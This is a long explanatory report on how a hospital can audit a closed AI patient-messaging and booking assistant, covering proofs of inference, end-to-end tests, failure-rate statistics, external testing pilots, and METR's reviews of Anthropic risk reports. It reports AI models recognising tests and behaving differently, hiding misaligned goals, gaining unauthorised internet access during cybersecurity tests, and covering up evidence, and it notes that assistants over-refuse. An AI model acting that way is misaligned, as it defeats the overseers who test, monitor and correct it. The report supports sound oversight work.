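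Such proofs were recently impractical for large models. In March 2026, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, put the cost of existing systems at hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the costs:

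- The commitment takes 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests.
- One H100 graphics chip proves about 110 tokens a second.
- A proof for a 1,024-token request takes up 18.78 MB, and checking it takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.
- Proving takes 72 to 94 times as much graphics-chip time as answering.

FlashProve also has limits that matter to a reviewer. Razzaq (2026) notes in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that it handles at most 1,024 tokens per request. A patient's record could easily be longer. Solberg (2026) adds in *Sable* that each proof covers a single token by default, and that a reply somebody has cut short still passes as a shorter reply. Solberg has an interest in the comparison because he built Sable, a competing system, but anyone can check these limits in FlashProve's published code.

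Sable proves the whole reply, including the random choice of words. Generating the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the reply, and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request to a 32-billion-parameter model. But the proofs leak information about the model's weights. An outsider could recover a closed model from about 20,000 proofs, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

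Both systems prove the computations of a substitute model that uses whole-number arithmetic, because ordinary model arithmetic gives slightly different results on different hardware. The top-ranked next token from FlashProve's substitute differed from the original model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable's main test model, the figure was 13.7%. A vendor using such proofs would have to serve the substitute to its customers.

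Song's FlashProve-Next tries to avoid this by checking random samples of the original computation. It also commits the vendor to its hidden prompts and sampling rules. The tradeoff is that, at the default settings, a vendor could skip almost half of the computation for every response and still pass.

The hospital wouldn't need a proof for every message. If a vendor substituted 10% of its answers, a random sample of 29, chosen after the answers were given, would have a 95% chance of including a substituted one. Proofs for all 29 would cost less than $2 at Sable's price. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that participants thought proving a model's version was feasible with current methods, and useful because it would let an auditor tell whether old test results still applied.

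Even a perfect proof would cover only the model, so every proof would still pass if the integrator switched off its output filter. Song explicitly excludes the truth of what outside tools return, and separate classifiers need their own commitments.

### When the model recognises a test

None of these checks can detect a model that behaves differently when it is being tested, because the weights, software and configuration are identical in both cases. Developers can't rule this out either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that the company's models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

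The reviewer can start by making the tests harder to recognise. Invented patients need ordinary names and long medical histories, and their messages should contain spelling mistakes and arrive through the normal login at normal times. Former patients could help write the messages.

In a better check, the hospital runs 500 real past messages, with the names changed, through the copy. Clinicians then mark the copy's drafts alongside the ones the live system wrote at the time, without knowing which is which. If the copy's drafts are clearly safer, either the copy differs from the live system or the model recognised the test. The reviewer may not be able to tell which, but shouldn't rely on the test results in either case. Like any comparison with live use, this check works only for common errors.

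An unchanged system can also become less safe. If the hospital opens the assistant to a children's clinic, every hash and proof will still match, but the reviewer tested it on messages about adults. And if the vendor was already serving a compressed model when the reviewer saved the first drafts, the weekly check would find no change and miss the compression.

### Changes that should reopen the review

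Brundage and colleagues recommend that reviewers state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. They also recommend periodic deep reviews, extra reviews after major changes or serious incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest. Repeating the whole review after every change would be wasteful, so the hospital should decide in advance which tests each kind of change requires.

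| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, new model version or new vendor | The 3,000 bookings, the emergency messages and the hostile tests; clinicians also check whether the planted unsafe drafts still resemble the model's mistakes |
| New system prompt | The weekly set at once; the bookings too if the prompt mentions them |
| New search code or permissions | The reading of the code and the hostile tests |
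| New booking tool or renumbered clinics | The 3,000 bookings |
| New filter or threshold | The 59 unsafe drafts |
| Fewer nurses or more messages per nurse | The planted drafts and the timing of emergencies |
| New group of patients or new use | The list of hazards, then every claim it affects |
| Serious incident | The claim that failed, after an investigation of the cause |
| Two alarms on the same day that nobody can explain | The same tests as for a new model |

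The last row gives the companies a reason to answer quickly. If the integrator can show that the model vendor only updated its serving software, the hospital may need to check only a small sample of bookings. If nobody explains the alarm within a few days, the hospital has to assume it is using a model it never tested. A clerk should then check every booking before it takes effect, until the reviewer has repeated the tests.

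## Testing the whole system from the outside

Once the copy's drafts match the live system's, the reviewer can test what the assistant does without anyone having to reveal how the model works. The integrator supplies the copy, and the hospital supplies the messages, the invented patients and the nurses.

### Judging a run by what changed

An end-to-end scenario specifies the state of the system at the start, what the patient writes, the correct state at the end, and any changes that must not happen. When the mother writes about her daughter's rash, neither of them has an appointment at the start. At the end, the daughter should have one skin appointment, and nothing else in the appointment book should have changed. A program can save the book before and after each run and compare the two copies, so the reviewer doesn't have to read 3,000 replies. The program should also check that the appointment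 given in the reply matches the one in the book.

Microsoft describes software that checks whether an agent called the right tools with the right parameters. This check is useful but not enough, because the integrator's software could change the patient number after the model makes a correct call.

The reviewer should also count unnecessary refusals, because an assistant can avoid wrong bookings by refusing to book anything. The *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) from AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit subsidiary of Singapore's IMDA, reports that testers of Changi Airport's chatbot measured what share of the requests it refused were ones it should have answered.

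The booking tool has to work during tests without affecting real patients. The hospital can set up a second installation of its booking software, fill it with invented patients, and direct all texts and emails to a dummy inbox. It should restore the same starting state before every run, or bookings from earlier runs will fill the slots that later runs need.

The second installation should also fail in the ways the real one does. If the real software sometimes saves an appointment but responds too late, the assistant might try again and book it twice. A copy that always responds promptly would hide this fault. In the Singapore tests, the firm Resaro removed values and inserted errors in 100 ordinary queries to an anti-money-laundering assistant.

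### Planting facts in patients' records

A reviewer can test whether the assistant shows one patient's record to another by planting a distinctive fact in each invented patient's file. One file might mention an allergy to quince, and another a childhood in Tromsø. The reviewer then logs in as a different patient, sends ordinary and hostile messages, and searches everything the system produces for the planted facts. Because each fact appears in only one file, the reviewer can tell which file a leak came from.

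A code such as "ZX-4471" is easy to search for in a model's replies, but the model may leave it out. A model that has read about one patient's quince allergy might reveal it by telling another patient to avoid quince jelly. The reviewer should therefore plant both kinds of fact and look for paraphrases as well as exact matches. Some of the invented patients should share a name or a date of birth, because the system's search is most likely to confuse those patients.

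The reviewer also needs to log in as the patient with the allergy and ask about it. If the assistant can't find the allergy even for that patient, the search may never read that part of the file, so finding no leaks is weak evidence that the system prevents them.

### Recording the calls between the parts

A planted fact can reach the model without appearing in the reply. To see this, the reviewer needs a recording of what the integrator's software sent to the model.

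The connection between the integrator's software and the model vendor is encrypted, so to record what passes between them, the integrator has to point its software at a relay. This is a small program that saves each request, passes it to the model vendor, and saves the answer before returning it. If the product lets customers use their own account with the model vendor, the hospital may be able to set up the relay itself.

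Each saved request contains everything the integrator sent to the model, including the system prompt, the patient's message, the passages from the record search, the tool descriptions and the name of the model version. Each saved answer contains the model's text and tool calls. The hospital can itself record every request for a patient's file and every command to the booking software.

A reviewer can locate a fault by comparing the recordings. Suppose the model's tool call names the daughter, but the command that reaches the booking software contains the mother's patient number. The integrator's software must have introduced the error. If the model's call had named the mother, the reviewer would look at the model and its instructions instead. The reviewer could also send the saved request to the same model version 50 times to find out how often the model makes that mistake.

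AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) shows why intermediate steps matter. Changi General Hospital in Singapore uses a language model to extract facts from colonoscopy reports and recommend when each patient needs another examination. SoftServe, an outside firm, tested the facts and the recommendations separately. It found that recommendations were sometimes right even when an extracted fact was wrong, because different facts can lead to the same recommendation. A tester who checked only the recommendations would have counted these runs as successes.

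A relay can't show what happens inside the model vendor's service, such as a filter blocking a message or a switch to another model. It does reveal the system prompt, which the integrator may consider a trade secret, so the recordings could stay on the integrator's computers, where the reviewer would read them under supervision. The hospital should remove the relay after the test, because in live use it would create another store of patients' records to protect.

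### Changing one part at a time

The reviewer can find out what a part contributes by removing or replacing it and running the same messages again. The hospital can do this with the parts it controls:

- It can replace a patient's long file with a single page that contains only the relevant facts. If the errors disappear, the search or the length of the file probably caused them.
- It can withdraw the assistant's permission to read scanned letters and see which drafts get worse.
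- It can have the daughter write from her own account instead of her mother's.
- It can save each draft before and after the nurse edits it, which shows how much of the final quality depends on her.

Two parts may protect against the same failure. The hospital's permissions and the integrator's search code might both stop the assistant from opening another patient's file, so removing only one would not expose the file. If the hospital lifts its own restriction in the test copy and the planted facts still don't leak, that is some evidence that the integrator's restriction works on its own.

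Because a language model's answers vary, some results will differ between two runs even if nothing has changed. The reviewer should run each message through the system with and without the part being tested, and look only at the messages whose results differ. Suppose removing the scanned letters makes 18 drafts worse and 4 better. If the letters made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in 200 tests.

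### How many clean runs the booking claim needs

The hospital's first claim is that fewer than 1 booking in 1,000 is for the wrong patient. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For small p, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

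The hospital's figure of roughly 3,000 clean bookings comes from this formula, which gives exactly 2,995 for an error rate below 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for a rate below 1 in 10,000. The 95% is a property of the method rather than the assistant, and means that an assistant with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have only a 5% chance of passing.

If a system fails on 0.01% of prompts, a tester needs about 92,000 prompts to have a 99.99% chance of seeing at least one failure. In a guest article in AI Verify Foundation's report, a co-founder of the testing firm Guardrails AI wrongly puts the number at about 10,000. That many prompts would give only a 63% chance.

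Suppose the reviewer makes 3,000 test bookings and 2 are wrong. The observed error rate is 1 in 1,500, but the upper bound rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 480, so the test doesn't support the claim. It doesn't refute the claim either, because an assistant with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would make 3 wrong bookings on average.

The table shows how many runs the reviewer needs if the plan allows for some errors. The times are based on six model calls per booking and a limit of ten calls a minute. The costs are based on $1.84 a run, the average that Kapoor and colleagues paid in their agent tests. A booking would probably cost less, since many of their tasks were much longer.

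| Rate to show | Wrong bookings allowed | Test bookings | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 2,995 | 30 hours | $5,500 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 1 | About 4,740 | 47 hours | $8,700 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2 | About 6,290 | 63 hours | $11,600 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 0 | 29,956 | 300 hours | $55,000 |

The shortest test is often a poor choice. An assistant with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times better than the hospital requires, would have a 26% chance of failing the 2,995-booking test by making at least one error. It would have only a 3% chance of failing the 6,290-booking test. If the hospital can spare 63 hours, it should choose the longer test.

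The reviewer has to make this choice before starting. If they begin with 2,995 bookings and extend the test after each error until the error count is low enough to pass, the risk of passing a bad system rises above 5%. With up to two extensions, an assistant with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass about 9% of the time.

### When clean runs prove less than they seem to

The calculation assumes the runs are independent. Suppose the reviewer writes 100 messages and sends each 30 times. If the wording of a message completely determined whether the booking was right, the 3,000 runs would count as only 100 independent runs, and the upper bound would be about 3% rather than 0.1%.

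In practice the answers vary somewhat, so repeats add some information. Statisticians estimate the effective number of runs as n / (1 + (m − 1)r), where n is the total number of runs, m is the number of repeats of each message, and r is the correlation between repeats of the same message. With 30 repeats and a correlation of 0.2, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 440 independent runs, which gives a bound of roughly 1 in 150. Writing 3,000 different messages is better. A language model can produce variations, but 3,000 variations on the same ten ideas may all miss the same problems.

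The test messages also have to resemble real ones. Suppose parents writing about their children make 5% of the bookings, and the assistant gets 4% of those wrong. Those errors alone would make 1 in 500 bookings wrong, but the assistant could easily pass a test that included no messages from parents. Schwartz and Waters warn that scripted tests miss much of the variation in how people phrase requests and adapt a system to their own purposes. The reviewer should draw the 3,000 messages in the same proportions as the hospital's real ones, then test extra messages from parents separately, because mixing them into the main set would distort the overall error rate.

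An error rate measured on ordinary messages doesn't apply to an attacker, who chooses the messages most likely to make the system fail and learns from each attempt. An attack that works once in 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 3,000. Even if one tester's attacks fail 3,000 times, a more skilled tester could still succeed. In Singapore, the testing firm Advai refined its attacks on a fact-checking service after learning how the system's steps passed work to each other.

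For hostile tests, the reviewer should report who attacked the system, what they knew, how long they tried and what they achieved. "Two experienced testers who had read the search code found no leak in five days" is more informative than a percentage.

### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

The hospital's limit of 1 in 1,000 is modest by the standards of safety engineering. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, mention a limit for civil airliners of one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. They argue that testing alone cannot show that complex software is this reliable.

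Their argument assumes that the observer had no earlier reason to trust the program and that failures occur at a constant average rate. After the program has run for t₀ hours without a failure, the chance that it runs for another t hours without one is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion more, the observer would need to have already watched it run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure.

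By the same reasoning, after a test with no errors, there is only an even chance that the next 3,000 bookings, about 15 days of normal use, will all be right.

Engineers usually have reasons to trust a program before testing it, but Littlewood and Strigini consider several and find them too weak to close such a large gap. A company may have built similar products that worked well, but nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, the chance of an eleventh success is 11/12, or 92%, by their formula. A mathematical proof applies to a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may not match reality. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but only modestly.

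Fixing the faults that testers find brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent ones appear first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so if the integrator changes the booking code after a wrong booking, the reviewer should restart the count.

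The statistical argument holds for language models too, because it doesn't depend on the kind of software tested. Their frequent updates make the problem worse, because a version may be replaced before a test has run long enough to show a very low failure rate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability with statistical tests.

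One solution Littlewood and Strigini discuss is to design the surroundings so that nobody has to depend on such extreme reliability. British guidance for nuclear plants did this by barring designers from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. The hospital's booking software could reject any appointment unless the patient confirms the name on it. A confirmation screen is simple enough to test thoroughly, although hurried patients might confirm the wrong name.

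Littlewood and Strigini explain that separate checks tend to fail on the same difficult cases, so adding a second check helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Suppose the filter and the nurse each miss 10% of unsafe drafts. If their errors were independent, only 1% would get past both. But if a fifth of the unsafe drafts are difficult, and the filter and the nurse each miss half of those and none of the others, 5% get past both. The hospital's third claim, that the two together stop at least 95%, would then have no margin. The 59 unsafe drafts therefore need to include enough difficult ones.

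### What outside testers did in Singapore

The best evidence on how such tests work in practice comes from the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which ran from February to May 2025. IMDA and AI Verify Foundation matched 17 organisations that had built or deployed AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications had to be in use or intended for use, and an outside firm had to test the whole application, not only the model. Twelve applications were for internal users and five were for the public.

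Most testers had partial access at most. Ten used their own testing platforms, which were hard to install inside the other organisation's network in the time available. They could still run their tests if the application accepted queries through an API or the organisation shared inputs, outputs or traces. In at least two cases, the tester worked in a staging environment, a separate copy of the application for testing.

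Many tests took a total of 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. Testers reported these obstacles:

| Obstacle | Applications affected, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Finding or generating suitable test data | 13 |
| API access, speed or capacity | 5 |
| Confidentiality, privacy or security limits | 5 |
| No detailed traces from inside the application | 4 |
| Too little access to subject experts | 4 |
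| Results that varied between runs | 3 |

Test data was a much more common problem than access, so a reviewer who spends months negotiating for a test copy but only a day writing test messages may be disappointed. But the organisations had volunteered for the pilot, and access is probably harder to get from a reluctant vendor.

Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases, though two ran tens or hundreds of thousands. Even if 300 independent cases all succeeded, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1%, ten times the hospital's limit for wrong bookings. SoftServe used about 100 anonymised medical reports, for which the same bound would be 3%. The test took about 30 hours of staff time, and running the model cost very little.

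*AI Verify Foundation*, by the software company Unique, describes external testing from the deployer's side. The testing firm QuantPi ran about 200 tests on Unique's assistant for investment research, half of them altered with typing errors or made deliberately difficult. QuantPi also tested the document search separately, which showed where poor search results led to poor answers. Unique worked about 16 hours on the project and QuantPi about 60. Unique withheld some internal parts to protect its intellectual property, and acknowledged that the small sample limited the statistical significance of the results.

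There is no public information on how well the 17 applications performed, and IMDA and AI Verify Foundation did not ask to see the results. The pilot is good evidence that outsiders can test working applications at moderate cost, but it doesn't show how often such applications fail.

Its successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, began on 7 July 2025, according to OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total probably includes the pilot's 17, since the latest group had 13. One of the 13 was another Changi General Hospital system, a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about treatment and doses.

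According to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), testers in the successor programme work in either the organisation's environment or their own, and the results stay confidential. In May 2026, Singapore also announced a programme to accredit testing firms. Accreditation could help a hospital choose a competent tester, but it wouldn't show how any product performed.

### Judging Epic's sepsis model from hospital records

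A customer can also learn about a closed system from records of its past use. *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on Cathy O'Neil's blog mathbabe, recommends using all the historical data available, because it shows how a system treated real people. The best-known medical example, which predates today's chatbots, involves a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which sells patient-record software, developed the model, and hundreds of US hospitals used it.

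*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the predictions of Epic's sepsis model with what happened to 27,697 patients in 38,455 hospital stays. It measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic's model scored 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that the model failed to identify two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and that Epic disputed the study.

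The dispute was partly about when sepsis begins. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but says its definition relied on billing codes and was not the one that matters to patients.

Results also differed between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports scores from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside studies of the first version. Epic released a second version in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It scored between 0.82 and 0.92, similar to or better than its scores in Epic's own tests.

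Even so, each hospital would have to choose its own settings. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 out of 100, while Emory Healthcare could set it at 37. At those settings, sepsis followed in only 13% of the visits with an alert at Michigan and 25% at Emory. A good result from another hospital therefore isn't enough to set up the system safely.

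These studies worked because hospitals had the model's scores and could later establish who had developed sepsis. A hospital that has not yet used a booking assistant has no such records, but it can create them with a silent trial. The assistant processes real messages without sending replies or making appointments, while clerks book as usual. The reviewer compares the bookings the assistant would have made with the clerks' bookings and investigates every difference, since the clerks make mistakes too. In 15 days this gives 3,000 realistic cases, all from the same season. The trial can't show how patients would respond to the assistant's questions.

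### Which of the hospital's claims these tests can settle

| Claim | What tests from outside can establish |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 booking in 1,000 is for the wrong patient | They can support or reject it, given a faithful copy and enough varied, realistic messages |
| The assistant never shows one patient's record to another | They can reject it with one confirmed leak, but they can't prove it |
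| The filter and the nurse together stop at least 95% of unsafe drafts | They can support or reject it if the integrator lets the reviewer insert unsafe drafts |
| A nurse sees every emergency message within ten minutes | They can reject it; with the hospital's own timing records, they can support a percentage |
| The integrator tests model changes before use | They can't settle it |

For the emergency claim, a sample of 299 independent emergencies would support a figure of 99% if nurses saw every one in time. Emergencies on the same busy night are not independent, so the sample should cover many different shifts.

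## Using documents, logs, interviews and vendors' own assurance

The evidence on whether the integrator tests model changes before using them comes from its release records and its engineers' memories. The hospital's reviewer needs a way to use that evidence without simply taking the integrator's word.

### Looking for the step that fails

In a claim-based review, a company writes down a claim, the evidence for it and the argument that connects the two. Safety engineers call this document a safety case. The reviewer then looks for a step that fails.

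Suppose the integrator argues that it tests every model change because its release software rejects any new model without a test report, and it supplies twelve dated reports from the past year as evidence. The reports might be inaccurate, or they might be accurate but cover only twelve of fifteen changes. Engineers might have a way around the release software in emergencies, or the tests might be so easy that any model would pass. The reviewer can check each possibility separately, so the integrator learns exactly what to fix.

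Anthropic's risk reports are much larger examples. The August 2026 report divides its case about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, into eight numbered claims. One is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice. This second claim has four subclaims, including one about experience with earlier models and one about tests of the new ones. A reviewer can accept one subclaim, reject another and work out how much of the conclusion is still supported.

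Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that outsiders can clearly confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to seize control. Numbering the claims doesn't solve this, because "very unlikely" is still a judgement. The hospital's claims are easier to check, because whether a booking is for the right patient is a matter of fact.

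### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR published five reviews of these reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), examined the argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the model itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal team's draft critique and samples of its test data.

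METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment depended on. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing down bad intentions, which could teach it to hide them. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic does not appear to have been trying to mislead METR, but a reviewer who accepted the first answer would have relied on a mistake.

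METR wanted to compare the checklist answers with the views of employees who had not seen those answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately. This is a good method, but METR had interviewed only one person by the time it published, so its finding of no substantial inconsistencies is weak evidence.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed part of the argument. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that hiding a bad motive or recognising a test might be simple enough to need no written reasoning. If so, the model's good behaviour in alignment tests would be less reassuring than Anthropic thought.

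METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) was more critical of the case for Opus 4.6. METR asked more than two dozen questions. Some answers resolved its objections, while others revealed new weaknesses. For example, Anthropic told METR that its scan for rewards for power-seeking had failed on 4% of training tasks, which staff had then given a basic check. METR agreed that the overall risk was very low but was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. The model might have recognised the tests as artificial, and the tests had already missed some minor misbehaviour.

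The clearest failure was in the evidence that Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) identified several problems:

- The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have produced the same result as sixteen who thought it was zero.
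- Five people first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. One of the five never directly answered the question, so "none" was inaccurate.
- The survey told employees that their answers would help to decide whether the model had reached a danger threshold, and one heading referred to abilities that "we don't expect to see".
- Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it.

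METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only the original report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because, after months of public use, nobody had reported that the model was automating research. In a case like this, a reviewer should record both that the conclusion was probably right for Opus 4.6 and that the same argument could give the wrong answer for the next model.

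Anthropic changed its reports in response. During the first review, significant objections fell from six to three and minor ones from 17 to nine, though some of the remaining ones were new. In March 2026, a revised report let METR drop two significant and six minor objections. These figures measure improvements in the reports, but the models may have been no safer than before.

In November 2026, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. According to Brinsa, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the report. The public version gave the acceleration as less than 2, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A reviewer who reads that a figure is "below the limit" should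 therefore ask for the figure.

METR's access varied between reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it removed nothing. Such a review can find weak reasoning, but it is unlikely to detect evidence the company fabricated or find evidence it missed. After its first review, METR acknowledged that it had assumed good faith for many claims and that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

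Even an honest vendor can be wrong about its own system. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers. If a reviewer had asked during those months whether the classifiers were working, a sincere employee could have given the wrong answer. A reviewer has to look at records of what the classifiers did to find such a gap.

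### Interviewing the people responsible for each part

The hospital's integrator may never have written a safety case. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, propose a way to assess a system from interviews and records:

1. The reviewer identifies people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and people whom the system affects.
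2. A responsibility matrix shows how involved each role should be at each of seven stages, from deciding what the system is for to monitoring it in use. The reviewer uses it to decide what to ask each person.
3. The reviewer interviews these people and collects the data, code, models and documents.
4. For each topic, the reviewer grades the process and the outcome separately, on a four-step scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading". On whether a system fits the organisation's work, for example, a team gets the lowest process grade if it never considered how people do the task today.
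5. A report gives the whole system one of four grades and recommends improvements. One grade is "inadequate access". The other three range from failing to meet baseline expectations to following best practice.

Separate grades for process and outcome would help the hospital. The hospital might have a thorough written rule for approving drafts and still send bad advice, or get good results only because one nurse is unusually careful. Kim and colleagues assume that good processes tend to produce good outcomes, but say that proving this would take long-term studies.

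The "inadequate access" grade prevents a company from passing by withholding evidence. But a single grade is too coarse for the hospital, whose reviewer might have plenty of evidence about bookings and none about model changes.

Kim and colleagues tried the framework on two systems. They interviewed four people about a tool that labelled documents at a large private firm, and seven about a tool that helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They report that the framework worked in both organisations and revealed problems specific to each system. They also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance. Kim and colleagues concluded from the trials and expert interviews that the framework was promising but needed to be more flexible, and that the timing of a review mattered.

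The research team acknowledges that this is early evidence. Its members ran the trials themselves and revised the framework between the two trials. The experts judged the framework after a ten-minute presentation. The private firm had already shut down its tool, so nobody could test whether the recommendations would have improved it. Neither trial included interviews with people affected by the system, although the framework calls for them. At the hospital, this would leave out patients, who may be the only ones who know that they gave up waiting for a reply and phoned instead.

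To check claims that depend on nurses, the hospital's reviewer should choose interviewees from the staff rota, including night shifts, because volunteers may be unusually satisfied or angry. Each nurse should answer before hearing what managers or the integrator said. "How many drafts did you change on your last shift?" is a better question than "Do you check every draft?", because the reviewer can compare the answer with the log.

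### Checking that the logs are complete

A log is useful only if the reviewer knows what is missing from it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how easily a search of logs can go wrong. Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests that someone had mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of runs it believed could have had internet access and found three incidents.

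The search missed a set of transcripts from other runs with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, and they contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other incidents of similar severity. Reading the original 141,000 transcripts more carefully would not have revealed the fourth incident, because the relevant transcript was not among them.

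The hospital can check the integrator's log for missing entries by comparing it with its own appointment book. The assistant makes about 6,000 bookings in 30 days. Suppose the log contains only 5,940. The missing 60 are only 1% of the total, but if 1 in 1,000 bookings were wrong, there would be six wrong bookings, and all six could be among the missing ones. This could easily happen if the software failed to write a log entry whenever the booking tool crashed.

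The reviewer should check the log and the appointment book against each other in both directions. Looking up a sample of bookings in the log reveals missing entries, and looking up a sample of log entries in the appointment book reveals bookings that were logged but never took effect. The reviewer should choose both samples at random, after the integrator has handed over a full list of entries, so that the integrator cannot prepare them.

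Logs also need protection from the system they describe. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and recommended treating the tools that record their actions as security-critical. The hospital's assistant has no tool for editing logs, but a coding agent with administrator permissions might be able to edit them. If the logs include a model's written reasoning, the reviewer should treat it as a clue rather than proof, because a model can act for reasons it never writes down.

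### Using logs to check the nurses' work

The hospital claims that a nurse sees every emergency message within ten minutes. The arrival time may come from the integrator's server and the opening time from the hospital's. If the integrator's clock is four minutes fast, a 13-minute wait will look like nine minutes. The reviewer can detect this by sending a test message and comparing the two times.

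Random sampling is a poor way to find missed emergencies because they are rare. Suppose patients send 1,000 messages a day and five describe an emergency. Clinicians read a random 1,000 of the messages that the assistant did not flag as urgent, and find no emergencies. The 95% upper bound on the rate of emergencies among unflagged messages is about 3 in 1,000, so the assistant could still be missing nearly three emergencies a day.

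The reviewer can find missed emergencies faster by using the hospital's other records. They can list patients who came to the emergency department within a day of writing to the assistant, and have a clinician read those patients' messages. This method misses patients who went to another hospital or recovered at home, so the reviewer can use it to reject the claim but not to establish the true rate.

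Logs can also show whether nurses had time to read the drafts they approved. If a nurse approved a 200-word draft three seconds after opening it, she didn't read it. A longer time is weaker evidence that she did, because she might have been talking to a colleague with the draft open. Planting unsafe drafts tests her attention more directly.

After an incident, the reviewer should combine everyone's records into one timeline. In this invented example, a patient with chest pain waited 41 minutes:

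| Time | Record | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Hospital's message log | The patient describes pressure in the chest |
| 02:11 | Integrator's log | The filter blocks the draft because it mentions a drug dose, and moves the message to a queue for handwritten replies |
| 02:14 | Hospital's screen log | The nurse checks the list of drafts, which is empty |
| 02:51 | Hospital's screen log | The nurse opens the queue and phones the patient |

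A reviewer with only the integrator's log would think the filter worked as designed, and one with only the hospital's log would think the nurse was slow. When the reviewer interviews the nurse, she explains that nobody had told the night staff about the queue and that she found it by chance. The reviewer should then find every message that entered the queue at night over the past 90 days and calculate how long each one waited.

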